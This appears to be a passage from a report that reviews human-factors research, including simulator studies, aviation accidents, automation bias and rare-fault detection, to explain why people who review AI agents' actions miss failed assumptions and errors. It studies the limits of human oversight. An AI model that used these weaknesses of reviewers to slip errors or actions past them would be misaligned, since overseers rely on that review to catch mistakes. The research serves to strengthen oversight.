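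Nuclear operators also work from detailed written procedures, but these may not fully protect them from a bad diagnosis. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis watched up to eleven crews from each of two plants handle demanding simulated emergencies, and found that the crews still needed their own understanding of what was happening because the procedures didn't fully cover the situation.

*Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* (Andersen, Kozin and Maier, 2018) re-examined recordings of five licensed crews in two such emergencies. In one, a steam generator developed a small leak, and then a pipe ruptured in another generator and obscured the leak's effects. Crews had to isolate both generators to avoid releasing radioactive material, but neither the procedures nor the displays made it clear that the first was damaged, so operators had to look for that information.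 Andersen and colleagues report that crews favoured evidence for what they already believed, and that some made errors by applying knowledge of their home plant to the simulated one, which was different. The procedures made this second problem worse.

Expertise did harm here, because a beginner would have had no home plant to generalise from. But the evidence is thin, because there were only five crews and the researchers searched the recordings for examples of biases they had chosen in advance. They might also have found examples of flexible thinking if they had looked for them.

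### Four ways of handling a blocked breathing tube

An anaesthesia study gives a reason to doubt that reviewers should be advised to keep an open mind and put off deciding. The nuclear studies seem to support that advice, because they suggest that people who form a diagnosis tend to stick with it.

Jenny Rudolph put 39 doctors training in anaesthesia through the same crisis in a full-scale simulator, with a mannequin as the patient. Each doctor took over care of a woman who needed an urgent appendix operation, and it soon became hard to get air into her lungs. Mucus was blocking the breathing tube, but the signs suggested bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways that anaesthetists often see and know how to treat. The drugs for bronchospasm didn't help, and a doctor who tried to pass a thin suction catheter down the tube could find that it wouldn't go through.

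Rudolph, Bradley Morrison and John Carroll describe the results in *The Dynamics of Action-Oriented Problem Solving* (2009), and sort the doctors into four types.

| Type | Doctors | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | Found no diagnosis to work with and did little |
| Fixated | 11 | Settled on one diagnosis, usually bronchospasm, and kept to it |
| Vagabond | 17 | Moved from one diagnosis to another without testing any of them properly |
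| Adaptive | 9 | Took up a plausible diagnosis, tested it by acting on it, and dropped it when it failed |

Only doctors in the adaptive group regularly found the blocked tube. The vagabonds, the largest group, were open-minded. They often thought of the right kind of explanation but dropped it before taking the steps that would have confirmed it. Some of them may have looked like cases of what De Keyser and Woods call "everything but that", but their problem was more a failure to follow through than a failure to consider the right explanation.

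The three researchers then built a mathematical model to explain how doctors with similar training could end up in such different groups. In the model, a doctor's belief in the leading diagnosis grows as the doctor interprets new signs in its favour, while each step of treatment produces information that can count against it. If alternative diagnoses come to mind too slowly, belief in the first one becomes strong enough to withstand contrary evidence, and the doctor becomes fixated. If they come to mind too quickly, the doctor abandons each diagnosis before treatment has had time to show whether it was right. Acting promptly helps because each step of treatment also tests the diagnosis.

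This fits the case of the nurse in the previous section who kept retesting a baby's blood sugar. The model makes an explanation precise, but it doesn't show that doctors actually think this way. The doctors were also all at a similar stage of training, so the study doesn't show whether twenty more years of practice would have moved them into the adaptive group.

The adaptive doctors learned by treating the patient. Someone reviewing an AI agent has no such way to test an idea if they can only approve or reject, but they are in a much better position if they can run a query or try the command on a copy of the data.

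### Landing before the storm

Flight crews make a related error when they keep to a plan that was sound when they made it, although the situation has changed and calls for another one. Judith Orasanu, a psychologist at NASA, called this a plan continuation error. A similar error can occur when a person approves an AI agent's plan and an assumption behind it fails an hour later.

American Airlines Flight 1420 left Dallas for Little Rock, Arkansas, on the evening of 1 June 1999, more than two hours late. Thunderstorms lay on both sides of the route and were moving towards the airport. The company's dispatcher compared the gap between them to a bowling alley and advised the crew to hurry and try to arrive before the storms. The captain was a chief pilot who had flown about 10,000 hours. The plan depended on the assumption that the aircraft would reach the runway before the storm did. The crew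 knew this and talked about the need to arrive quickly.

The signs that the assumption was failing came one at a time over the last quarter of an hour. The controller reported strong, gusting winds, and the pilots discussed how much crosswind they were allowed to land in. They then received a warning of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that can push an aircraft into the ground. The crew asked for a different runway to land into the new wind, and the controller agreed. They lost sight of the airport behind cloud and switched to an instrument approach. The controller reported heavy rain at the airport and reduced visibility. The pilots checked the visibility and found that it still met the minimum for landing. Another wind shear warning followed, with winds above the company's crosswind limit for a wet runway, and visibility fell again.

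The crew landed at 11:50 p.m. In the rush, they had not armed the spoilers, panels on the wings that press an aircraft onto its wheels so that the brakes can grip. The aircraft slid off the end of the runway and broke apart on a structure supporting approach lights. The captain and ten passengers died. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the crew should have abandoned the approach once the storms reached the airport area, and should have made sure that the spoilers had extended.

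By this report's definition, the pilots had done much of the tracking. They knew that the plan depended on arriving before the storm and what evidence would show that the storm had arrived first, and the controller kept giving them that evidence. Their responses to the individual reports were mostly sensible. But they answered a series of smaller questions, such as whether the visibility was legal and whether another runway was better, and each answer let them continue. They don't seem to have asked whether the storm had already arrived. An overseer who approves an agent's actions one by one could easily do the same.

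### Experts who look and don't see

Accidents and simulated crises involve too many factors to show exactly where noticing fails. The crew of Flight 1420, for instance, were tired and under time pressure. Experts still missed things in two sets of experiments that removed most of these complications.

Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet asked strong chess players to find the shortest win in a position that had two: a well-known sequence ending in checkmate in five moves, and a less familiar one that took three. Many found the familiar win, said they were looking for a better one, and never found it. When the researchers changed the position slightly so that the familiar sequence no longer worked, comparable players found the three-move win. The shorter win was therefore within the first group's ability, and their first idea had kept them from seeing it.

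*Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008) tracked players' eye movements to find out how their first idea kept them from finding a better one. While the players reported searching for a better solution, their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the one they already had. Their reports were sincere, but their first idea still determined where they looked, and they had no way of noticing this.

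In a companion paper on the supposed inflexibility of experts, the same researchers compared players of different strengths. When the familiar solution was present, experts performed at about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. Beginners can't be misled in this way because they don't know the familiar sequence, but among players who did know it, the stronger ones were held back less.

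Asking human reviewers whether they have considered alternatives won't reveal much, because the chess players would have said yes in good faith. The players also had an easier task than most overseers, since they knew that a better solution might exist and could see the whole position. On the other hand, a five-move checkmate still wins the game, so they had less reason to abandon it than a doctor has to abandon a treatment that isn't working.

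In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of lungs for nodules, small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't report seeing it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

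The radiologists were much better than people without medical training at the task they were given, finding 55% of the nodules compared with 12%. But 20 of the 24 radiologists missed the gorilla, as did all 25 untrained people. This difference is too small to show with any confidence that training helps people notice the unexpected.

The gorilla study separates skill at finding the faults one is looking for from skill at noticing anything else. A reviewer who is excellent at checking an agent's code for security holes may still overlook that the code runs on the wrong database. The study also shows that a record of what was on a reviewer's screen, or even of where the reviewer looked, can't establish what the reviewer saw. However, a gorilla in a lung isn't a medical finding, and missing it harms no patient. Some radiologists would also object that a search for small white spots ought to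 ignore everything that doesn't look like one.

### The objection from hindsight

Investigators study accidents because detection failed, and they know which signs turned out to matter. Leveson's caution about warning signs, mentioned earlier, applies to every accident in this section. At Three Mile Island, someone who already knows about the valve can easily pick out the hot pipe from a hundred alarms.

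Experiments show that knowing the outcome distorts judgment, an effect called outcome bias. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, describe a study in which anaesthesiologists rated the care that patients had received in their own field. The descriptions of the care were identical, but raters who read that the patient had come to harm judged it substandard, while those who read that the outcome was neutral judged it acceptable.

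Hindsight bias is the tendency to think that what happened was more predictable than it was. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff began in the 1970s, people who knew how an event had turned out gave that outcome a higher probability than people who didn't know, even when Fischhoff told them to ignore their knowledge. Warning them about the bias didn't get rid of it. They also misremembered what they had originally expected. The bias affects the definition of fixation, because someone has to decide which signs were opportunities to revise the assessment, and that person normally knows the answer.

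The objection is strongest when investigators look only at accidents. Dale Rhoda and Margita Pawlak, of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, used radar records to study how airline pilots responded to thunderstorms near the Dallas airport. In about two-thirds of the encounters, the pilots flew through the storm, and their flights ended without an accident. The crew of Flight 1420 did roughly what their colleagues did, with a worse result. The comparison seems to show that continuing was an ordinary habit in the profession, and riskier than its usual outcome suggested, rather than that the crew weren't fixated.

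Woods and colleagues suggest judging people by what similar practitioners would have thought or done in the same situation, and looking for earlier incidents that began in the same way but ended harmlessly. After an airliner crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, people in the industry recalled several flights in which pilots had made similar mistakes with the automation. On at least one, the aircraft had begun an unexpectedly steep descent, but an alarm alerted the crew in time to climb away.

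They also warn against assuming that people should react to every piece of contrary evidence. Many alarms are false, and an operator who pursues each one may never form a coherent picture of the plant. Woods and Cook argue that people act rationally given their knowledge, attention and goals, and that this "local" rationality explains both their successes and their failures. But some of the doctors in Rudolph's simulator found the blocked tube with the same training and the same signs as the others, so local rationality does not excuse everyone who missed it.

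Simulator studies answer part of the objection because the researcher chooses the fault before anyone responds to it. Every participant faces the same problem, including those who solve it, and a recording shows what each person could see at the time. When 39 doctors are given the same case and 9 adapt while 11 fixate, the difference can't come from studying only disasters.

Hindsight can still bias the scoring, because the experts who score the recordings usually know the fault and may read hesitation or stubbornness into an innocent remark. Simulator studies also can't measure how common fixation is in ordinary work. Rudolph's case was built to lead doctors towards bronchospasm, but an anaesthetist who suspects bronchospasm in everyday practice is probably right. People in a simulator know something is about to go wrong, which ought to make them more alert than a reviewer near the end of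 a long series of harmless approvals.

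## Measurements of what people supervising automation know about its state

When a crew misses a fault, their behaviour alone seldom shows whether they lacked the relevant fact or misunderstood it. Researchers who study automation try to find out by interrupting people mid-task and asking them what is going on. Many of these people watch a machine work and take over when it fails, so they are more like AI reviewers than firefighters or anaesthetists are.

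### Three levels and a frozen simulator

Most of this research uses a definition of situation awareness that the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1995. It has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and foreseeing what will happen next. An air traffic controller might see two aircraft at the same altitude (level 1), understand that their courses cross (level 2) and foresee that they will be dangerously close in three minutes (level 3). Seeing the sign that an assumption has failed is level 1, and interpreting it correctly is level 2.

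Endsley also devised the best-known measure of situation awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). A person works in a simulator that freezes at an unpredictable moment. The screens go blank, and the person answers questions such as how high a certain aircraft is flying or which two aircraft will soon conflict. The researchers then compare the answers with the state of the simulator when it froze. In *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, Endsley and Rodgers (1997) questioned 20 professional air traffic controllers who were only watching traffic, much as a controller might if a computer did the controlling.

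Asking reviewers about an assumption draws their attention to it. The method partly avoids this problem if its questions cover many topics and come at random times, because a single question then reveals little about what matters. But someone who has been asked about an aircraft's altitude may well pay more attention to altitudes afterwards.

A more serious limitation is that SAGAT tests memory. A controller who can't recall an aircraft's speed may know where to find it and look it up whenever it matters. Likewise, an engineer who never remembers which database is connected, but always checks before approving a deletion, would score poorly despite doing the job well.

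### Taking over when automation fails

People who have been watching automation are often slow to take over when it fails. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris studied it by having people choose routes for a car. Some chose without help. Others had an expert system that recommended a route, acted once they agreed, acted unless they vetoed it, or did everything on its own. Then the expert system failed, and everyone had to choose without it.

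People who had relied more on the system took longer to decide after the failure, and they had also been less aware of the situation beforehand. The loss of awareness was greatest under full automation. People in that condition knew the individual facts about as well as people who had worked by hand, but they understood less about what the facts meant for the choice of route. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because they had taken in information passively instead of using it to make decisions. The trainee nurse who turned up the incubator similarly read the temperature correctly but misunderstood what it meant.

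The intermediate levels of automation in this study resemble the ways people use AI agents today. An agent that asks before each action is like the system that acted once the person agreed. If the result carries over to agents, people who approve each action should keep some understanding of what is happening, though less than if they did the work themselves. But the navigation task was simple, and the participants lacked the knowledge that people build up over a career.

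In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people in a simulated control task were more aware of the situation when a computer chose among the options, perhaps because they had more time to look around. More automation therefore doesn't always reduce awareness. However, people recovered worst from a failure when the computer had been carrying out the actions.

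In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and ranked each system by its degree of automation. This rises as the machine does more of the work and moves from gathering information to interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At higher degrees of automation, people and machines did better on routine work and people had less to do. But people's situation awareness tended to fall, and so did their performance when the automation failed. These declines were most likely once a system went from interpreting information to choosing what to do, as nearly every AI agent does.

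The same trade-off may not hold for professionals. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for it among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and didn't find it. Perhaps the operators knew the plant well enough to keep up with the automation, or perhaps their work varied too much for the effect to show. Either way, it would be rash to assume the effect is as large for a senior engineer as it is in a simple laboratory task.

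General Aviation News (2009) describes an experiment on automated air traffic control by Arathi Sethumadhavan, a psychologist at Texas Tech University. Even after the automation had failed once, the groups with more automation were less aware of the traffic and slower to detect the next failure than the groups with less. The first failure had given them reason to be suspicious, so too much trust in the system can't have been the only cause.

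A person can sometimes prevent an accident without knowing what has failed. In *Characteristics of Dynamic Positioning Operators' Situation Awareness and Decision Making*, Øvergård, Sorensen and colleagues (2014) interviewed 13 experienced operators of systems that hold a ship in place by controlling its propellers and thrusters. The operators described 24 incidents that they had brought under control. They realised that something was wrong before the situation escalated in 19 of these incidents, but identified the cause in time in only 10. They expected the incident before it happened in only 5.

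Øvergård and colleagues think the nine cases challenge the idea that people build awareness from the first level upwards. This seems partly a matter of definition, because an operator who knows that the ship is in trouble has presumably perceived something, even if it isn't the cause. In practice, a reviewer who can stop an agent may not need to know which assumption has failed, as long as stopping is safe and something looks wrong. As with Klein's interviews, though, these recollections can't show how often people become suspicious in time.

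### Air traffic controllers with a false picture

*Overcoming representational errors in complex environments* (Jones and Endsley, 2000) is the study closest to the subject of this report. It examined representational errors, in which people see the right information but fit it into the wrong picture of the situation. The experimenters gave air traffic controllers misinformation during a high-fidelity simulation, and later supplied cues from which the controllers could have discovered that it was wrong.

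The cues differed in how they related to the controllers' schema, the organised beliefs and expectations that a person uses to make sense of a situation, much like a frame in Klein's theory. Suppose, for example, that a controller wrongly believes a flight is about to land at a small airport nearby.

| Kind of cue | What the controller might encounter |
|---|---|
| Bizarre | The pilot asks about the weather at an airport a thousand miles away |
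| Irrelevant | The aircraft is too heavy for the small airport's runway, but the controller isn't thinking about runways |
| Unexpected | The pilot asks to climb |
| Absence of something expected | The pilot never asks to descend |

Jones and Endsley predicted that bizarre cues would affect controllers' awareness more than irrelevant ones, and they did. This makes sense, because people can ignore an irrelevant fact but need to explain one that conflicts with their understanding of the situation. They also predicted that an unexpected event would have more effect than the absence of an expected one, reasoning that people overlook what doesn't happen, but the results did not support this. *Reducing Situation Awareness Errors in Air Traffic Control* (Jones, 1997), an earlier conference paper on what appears to be the same experiment, reports no difference between the two.

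The second result is mildly encouraging. It suggests that people may notice silence more often than one might expect, as the naval commander did when he doubted the Exocet report because the other ships were silent. But finding no difference doesn't prove that people notice silence as readily as an event. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, and both kinds of cue may have had weak effects. Jones also stresses how difficult it was to prevent these errors.

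Like Rudolph's simulated crisis, the experiment can't show how often people hold on to false beliefs in ordinary work, because the experimenters chose how strong the cues were. It is better at showing which kinds of evidence can get people to correct a false belief.

If the difference between bizarre and irrelevant cues holds for AI oversight, reviewers are at a disadvantage, because agents often produce irrelevant cues, which are the weaker kind. The unpacking of the old archive in Grigorev's terminal was an irrelevant cue. A message that the agent was about to delete two and a half years of homework would have been a bizarre one.

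A false picture of the situation is probably not the most common problem. In an earlier study of aviation incident reports, the same two researchers classified about three-quarters of situation awareness errors as failures to perceive information and only about a fifth as failures to understand it. But people can report only the errors they discover, so these figures could easily understate how often people have the facts and misread them.

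### Pilots and the modes of their autopilots

A supervisor can also be wrong about the state of the machine. Modern aircraft have many automatic modes, and the same action by a pilot can have different effects depending on which mode is active. Asiana Airlines Flight 214 crashed at San Francisco in July 2013, killing three passengers, after its crew lost track of which mode was active. The pilot assumed that the autothrottle would keep the aircraft at a safe speed during the approach, as it normally did. But he had selected a mode that made the aircraft start to climb, and when he pulled the thrust levers back to stop the climb, the autothrottle switched to a setting in which it no longer controlled speed. The display showed the change, but neither the pilot nor the instructor beside him, who had long experience of the aircraft, noticed until it was too low and slow to recover.

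In 1994, Nadine Sarter and David Woods gave 20 Boeing 737 airline pilots a simulated flight to test their knowledge of the plane's flight management system. The pilots managed routine tasks well. Most of their difficulties came in unusual situations with little time, such as an aborted take-off, because they had lost track of the active mode or didn't understand how the modes worked together. Routine flying had never exposed these gaps, so even pilots with years of experience could be unaware of them.

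In a study published in 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Wickens recorded the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747 pilots during a simulated flight. The pilots watched basic information such as speed and altitude far more than the indicators that showed what the automation was doing. They often didn't check that a mode they had selected had come on, and often missed changes the automation made by itself. Sometimes they looked at an indicator but didn't work out what it meant for the flight.

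Experience may encourage this habit. A pilot who has selected the same mode thousands of times has almost always seen it engage, and when it doesn't, the speed or altitude will usually reveal the problem soon enough. Skipping the check is reasonable on most flights, but it fails when the aircraft is near the ground or the consequences take time to appear. Poor design makes the problem worse. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* attributes most unexpected behaviour by automation to a wrong understanding of how the system works and too little information about its current state. The pilots in these experiments had both problems.

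The effect of an AI agent's commands depends on settings that are easy to overlook, such as which account is logged in, which folder is open and whether the agent has to ask permission. In Grigorev's case, the state file worked like an autopilot mode, because it determined what the "destroy" command would delete. A reviewer who reads each command closely but seldom checks the settings makes much the same mistake as the pilots.

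### Is situation awareness an explanation?

Investigators often write that an accident happened because someone lost situation awareness. The psychologist John Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, accepts the term as a description of something worth studying, but cautions that situation awareness is easily "presented as the cause of itself". For example, saying that a pilot missed a mode change because he had lost situation awareness only renames the failure if the sole evidence for the loss is that he missed the change.

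Other critics add that the phrase shifts blame onto individuals. If good operators are supposed to maintain awareness, losing it starts to sound like negligence, even when the display was confusing. Prosecutors have used the idea against a ship's officer in court.

Endsley replied that situation awareness is a valid and distinct concept, and that it helps designers find out which information a display fails to convey. She also denied that using it means blaming the operator. The best answer to the charge of circularity is her own method, SAGAT, which measures what people know before anything has gone wrong. A researcher can then test whether people who know less go on to perform worse, and may find that they don't. Endsley and Kiris made a prediction of this kind about delays after a failure, and it held up. Accident reports that infer lost awareness from the accident itself are still open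 to the charge.

Awareness seems to be only weakly linked to performance. Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues combined the available studies and found an average correlation of about 0.26, so differences in measured awareness accounted for roughly 7% of the differences in performance. This may be partly because questionnaires measure awareness badly. But people can also understand a situation and be unable to act on it, or do the right thing by luck, so a reviewer's score on an awareness test would be a poor substitute for counting the faults they catch.

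### Bainbridge's argument and the loss of practice

The experiments above cover minutes or hours, but the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge was concerned with what happens over years. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people with whatever the designers couldn't automate. This usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

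Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both monitoring a process and taking it over. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and an up-to-date understanding of the process, which operators build by controlling it. Monitoring is difficult because people can't stay attentive for long when almost nothing happens. And if the machine was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, it's unclear how the operator can tell when a decision is wrong. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant often do well because they used to run it by hand, but their successors won't have had that training.

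Tests of pilots partly support her. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of the automation switched off. Most could still fly by hand reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that the automation normally handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Noticing a failed assumption depends much more on these mental skills than on flying by hand.

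The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

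A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but the study can't show that the AI caused it. The study didn't randomly assign patients to be examined with or without the AI, and it had no comparison centres that never introduced it. The four centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more hurried. If the AI was responsible, three months seems a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to point things out and searched less actively, which might be easier to reverse. The study also didn't test whether doctors noticed growths that the AI had missed, only how they performed without it. But a doctor can catch such a miss only by finding the growth unaided, so the result is still worrying.

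The closest evidence for Bainbridge's point about successors comes from programming. In early 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an experiment in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz soon afterwards, those who used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write everything. One short session can't show what happens over a career, and the assistant users might have caught up with more practice. If developers who learn this way don't catch up, companies will eventually have reviewers who have approved a lot of code but seldom worked out for themselves why a program was failing.

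## Experiments in which experts were given wrong machine advice

The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment were still learning the library whose code they had to judge. Other researchers have given wrong machine advice to people who already knew their field, such as airline pilots, blood bank technologists and doctors. Two research groups specifically studied the advice a program gives when one of its designers' assumptions is false.

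### A flight planner that treated forecasts as certain

In the early 1990s, Philip Smith, Elaine McCoy and Charles Layton worked on a program to help pilots change their route mid-flight, for example to get around a storm. They worried about brittleness, the tendency of such programs to work well in the situations their designers foresaw and badly in others. The usual safeguard was to leave the final decision to a person. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested this safeguard on 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of flying for commercial airlines.

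Each pilot used one of three versions of the program. In the simplest, the pilot sketched a route on a map and the computer worked out the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes. In the second, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The third did all this and also suggested a new route unasked as soon as it detected a problem with the original. All three gave access to the same weather data.

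The program planned as if weather forecasts were certain. In most situations this did little harm, but the researchers included a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio where it led to bad advice. Thunderstorms were scattered over a large area, and the program suggested an eastern route that avoided all the forecast rain and turbulence but passed between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are very changeable, and these two could have merged. A western route was bumpier towards the end but a much better choice.

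One of the ten pilots who could only sketch chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten who could ask the computer for a route and four of the ten who received its suggestion automatically. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment, stress that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. If the design made no difference, a gap at least this wide between two groups of ten would still occur about 30% of the time.

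The pilots also thought aloud as they worked, and their comments were more informative than the count. Nine of the ten who received the automatic suggestion worked out routes on both sides of the weather in detail, compared with five of the ten who could only sketch. But several pilots with the suggestion then rejected the western route solely because turbulence was forecast on its last third. That left the computer's route, which they took without asking what would happen if the storms moved. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

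For this reason, Smith and colleagues think that a label like "overreliance" explains very little. They instead start from what each version of the program led pilots to look at. In an easier case, with a single line of storms, pilots who had to sketch a route clicked from one navigation point to the next and saw that one leg passed close to the forecast storm. Some wondered whether the storm might move further than predicted, and six of the ten stayed further from it than the computer would have. Nearly all the pilots who got a route from the computer looked at it on a map of the whole country, where it seemed comfortably clear of the weather.

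All of these pilots knew that forecasts can be wrong. Drawing the route themselves reminded some of them of this when it mattered, but being given a finished route seldom did. The suggestion seems to have interfered with the first step in tracking an assumption, which here was recognizing that the decision depended on the forecast.

Pilots also made poor choices when they sketched routes without the computer's suggestions. The one sketching pilot who chose the eastern route decided on one navigation point at a time, always moving away from the nearest storm, and never compared the whole route with a western one. The crew of Flight 1420 made a similar mistake, answering a series of small questions but missing the large one. Another pilot sketched a route around the entire storm system that used 24% more fuel than the western route. In a different case, four of the ten sketching pilots turned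 south into a headwind, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel, while all ten who received the automatic suggestion went north. Whether the suggestions helped or did harm depended on whether the program's assumptions were good enough, and the screen did not show whether they were.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, also studied 27 airline dispatchers. Dispatchers plan flights from the ground for a living, so including them helps to answer the objection that the pilots were out of practice at the task. The researchers concluded that an early suggestion affects how people assess the situation, as well as how they compare the options.

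Professionals don't always accept what a computer proposes. When Alaska Airlines tried out a newer flight-planning AI for six months from mid-2020, its dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions, according to Aerospace America. That figure can't show whether they refused the right ones.

### A program that criticised the user's reasoning

Smith also worked with Stephanie Guerlain on a program for blood banks. Before a transfusion, a technologist must identify the antibodies in the patient's blood, because some would attack the donor's red cells. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with a set of red cells whose surface markers are known. If a cell with a certain marker doesn't react, the technologist normally rules out the antibody to that marker. This step assumes that the antibody, if present, would be strong enough to react. Sometimes an antibody is present but too weak to react,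 and then a person or a program can apply the rule perfectly and still reach the wrong answer.

A program can propose an answer for the technologist to check, as the flight planner did, or it can let the technologist work through the case and flag a step that looks mistaken or is missing. The difference should matter most when the case lies outside the program's knowledge. A technologist who is given a proposal then sees a wrong answer before thinking about the case, while one who gets criticism has at least done their own analysis. The program can still mislead them by flagging a correct step, or by not flagging a wrong one, which the technologist may take as approval.

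In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists who used a critic with others who had no help. Across four cases, those with the critic misdiagnosed far fewer, a difference that would arise by chance less than five times in a million. On the one case outside the program's competence, they showed only a trend towards improvement. This is mildly encouraging, because it gives no sign that the critic made people worse on that case. But a small experiment might also show such a trend if the critic had no effect on cases of that kind.

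The comparison with unaided technologists also can't show that criticism is better than a proposal. In separate work, Guerlain's group compared a critic with a version of the program that did part of the reasoning itself. Technologists did better with the critic when that reasoning didn't suit the case.

Most AI agents make proposals for a person to review. The reviewer could instead write a plan first and ask the agent to look for flaws in it, but would then have to do much of the work that the agent was supposed to save.

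### Automation bias and complacency

The pilots using the flight planner had to think of a possibility without any hint of it on the screen. In Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka's cockpit experiments, the instrument panel showed evidence that the machine was wrong, but pilots often missed it.

Mosier and Skitka coined the term "automation bias" for when people use a machine's advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves. It leads to omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it.

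In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed, for example by not changing altitude as instructed. The displays showed what had happened, but the pilots missed more than half of these failures. Later in the flight, a message falsely reported an engine fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. The pilots said they wouldn't rely on such a message alone, but those who received it shut the engine down. Many of them later remembered other signs of fire that hadn't been there.

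These false memories are a reason to doubt what reviewers say about their own checks, as are the chess players' sincere reports of looking for a better move.

The 1998 study had no comparison group without automation, so it can't show how many failures the pilots would have missed anyway. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick included one in a 1999 study, which used students and a simpler flight task. All the students had gauges to watch, and some also had a computer that usually warned them when something needed a response. When the computer gave no warning of such an event, 59% of the students using it responded correctly, compared with 97% of those who had only gauges.

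Complacency, a closely related problem, means watching an automated process too little because it usually works. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had students steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched the engines. The students noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. Students whose only task was to watch the system noticed almost all of its failures. Those with all three tasks had evidently shifted their attention to steering and fuel, which seemed to need it.

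The engineer and psychologist Neville Moray objected that checking a reliable machine only occasionally may be sensible, since nobody can watch everything at once. A person who looks as often as they should will still miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To prove complacency, researchers would have to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often. Few studies have done this. Moray's objection affects whom to blame, but an organisation that relies on people to catch failures has the same problem whether or not their neglect is rational.

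Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010. They concluded that complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as beginners, that practice alone doesn't remove complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Two-person crews were also affected. They thought both problems come largely from how people distribute their attention, and that a person can look at the instrument that contradicts the machine without taking in what it shows, much as the radiologists looked straight at a gorilla without noticing it.

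Wrong machine advice affects experts, but it may affect them less than beginners. Mosier and Skitka tested airline pilots in one experiment and students in another, with different tasks and different failures, so comparing the error rates doesn't show how much expertise helps. To measure that, researchers have to give the same wrong advice to people with different levels of expertise.

### Why people miss rare faults

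In most experiments with wrong advice, the advice is wrong quite often, which makes participants look better at catching errors than they would if errors were rarer. People miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for a tool, much as a security officer searches X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

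Later experiments suggested that people had become readier to say that nothing was there and often gave up the search sooner, but that their ability to tell a tool from clutter, which signal detection theory calls sensitivity, stayed roughly the same. That shift is partly rational when targets are rare, but it becomes dangerous when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as with weapons and tumours.

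Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped a set of mammograms into the ordinary work of a breast screening service, where cancer is rare, and also had radiologists read the set in a session where half the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the session. An earlier experiment by David Gur and colleagues varied how common abnormalities were in chest images and found no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. The two results may not conflict, because Gur's measure of accuracy reflected how well radiologists could tell normal from abnormal images, and Wolfe's group also found that ability to be fairly stable.

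If reviewers of AI behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of its errors as errors become rarer. Applying the rates from the luggage experiment to 1,000 proposals illustrates this.

| Faulty proposals | Share missed | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 10 | 30% | 3 |

The better AI is still safer, since 3 faults get through instead of 16. But although it produces a tenth as many faults, the harm falls only to about a fifth, because the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. The danger is that people will give a more reliable AI more authority, such as access to live systems, while still counting on the reviewer to catch as large a share of its mistakes as before.

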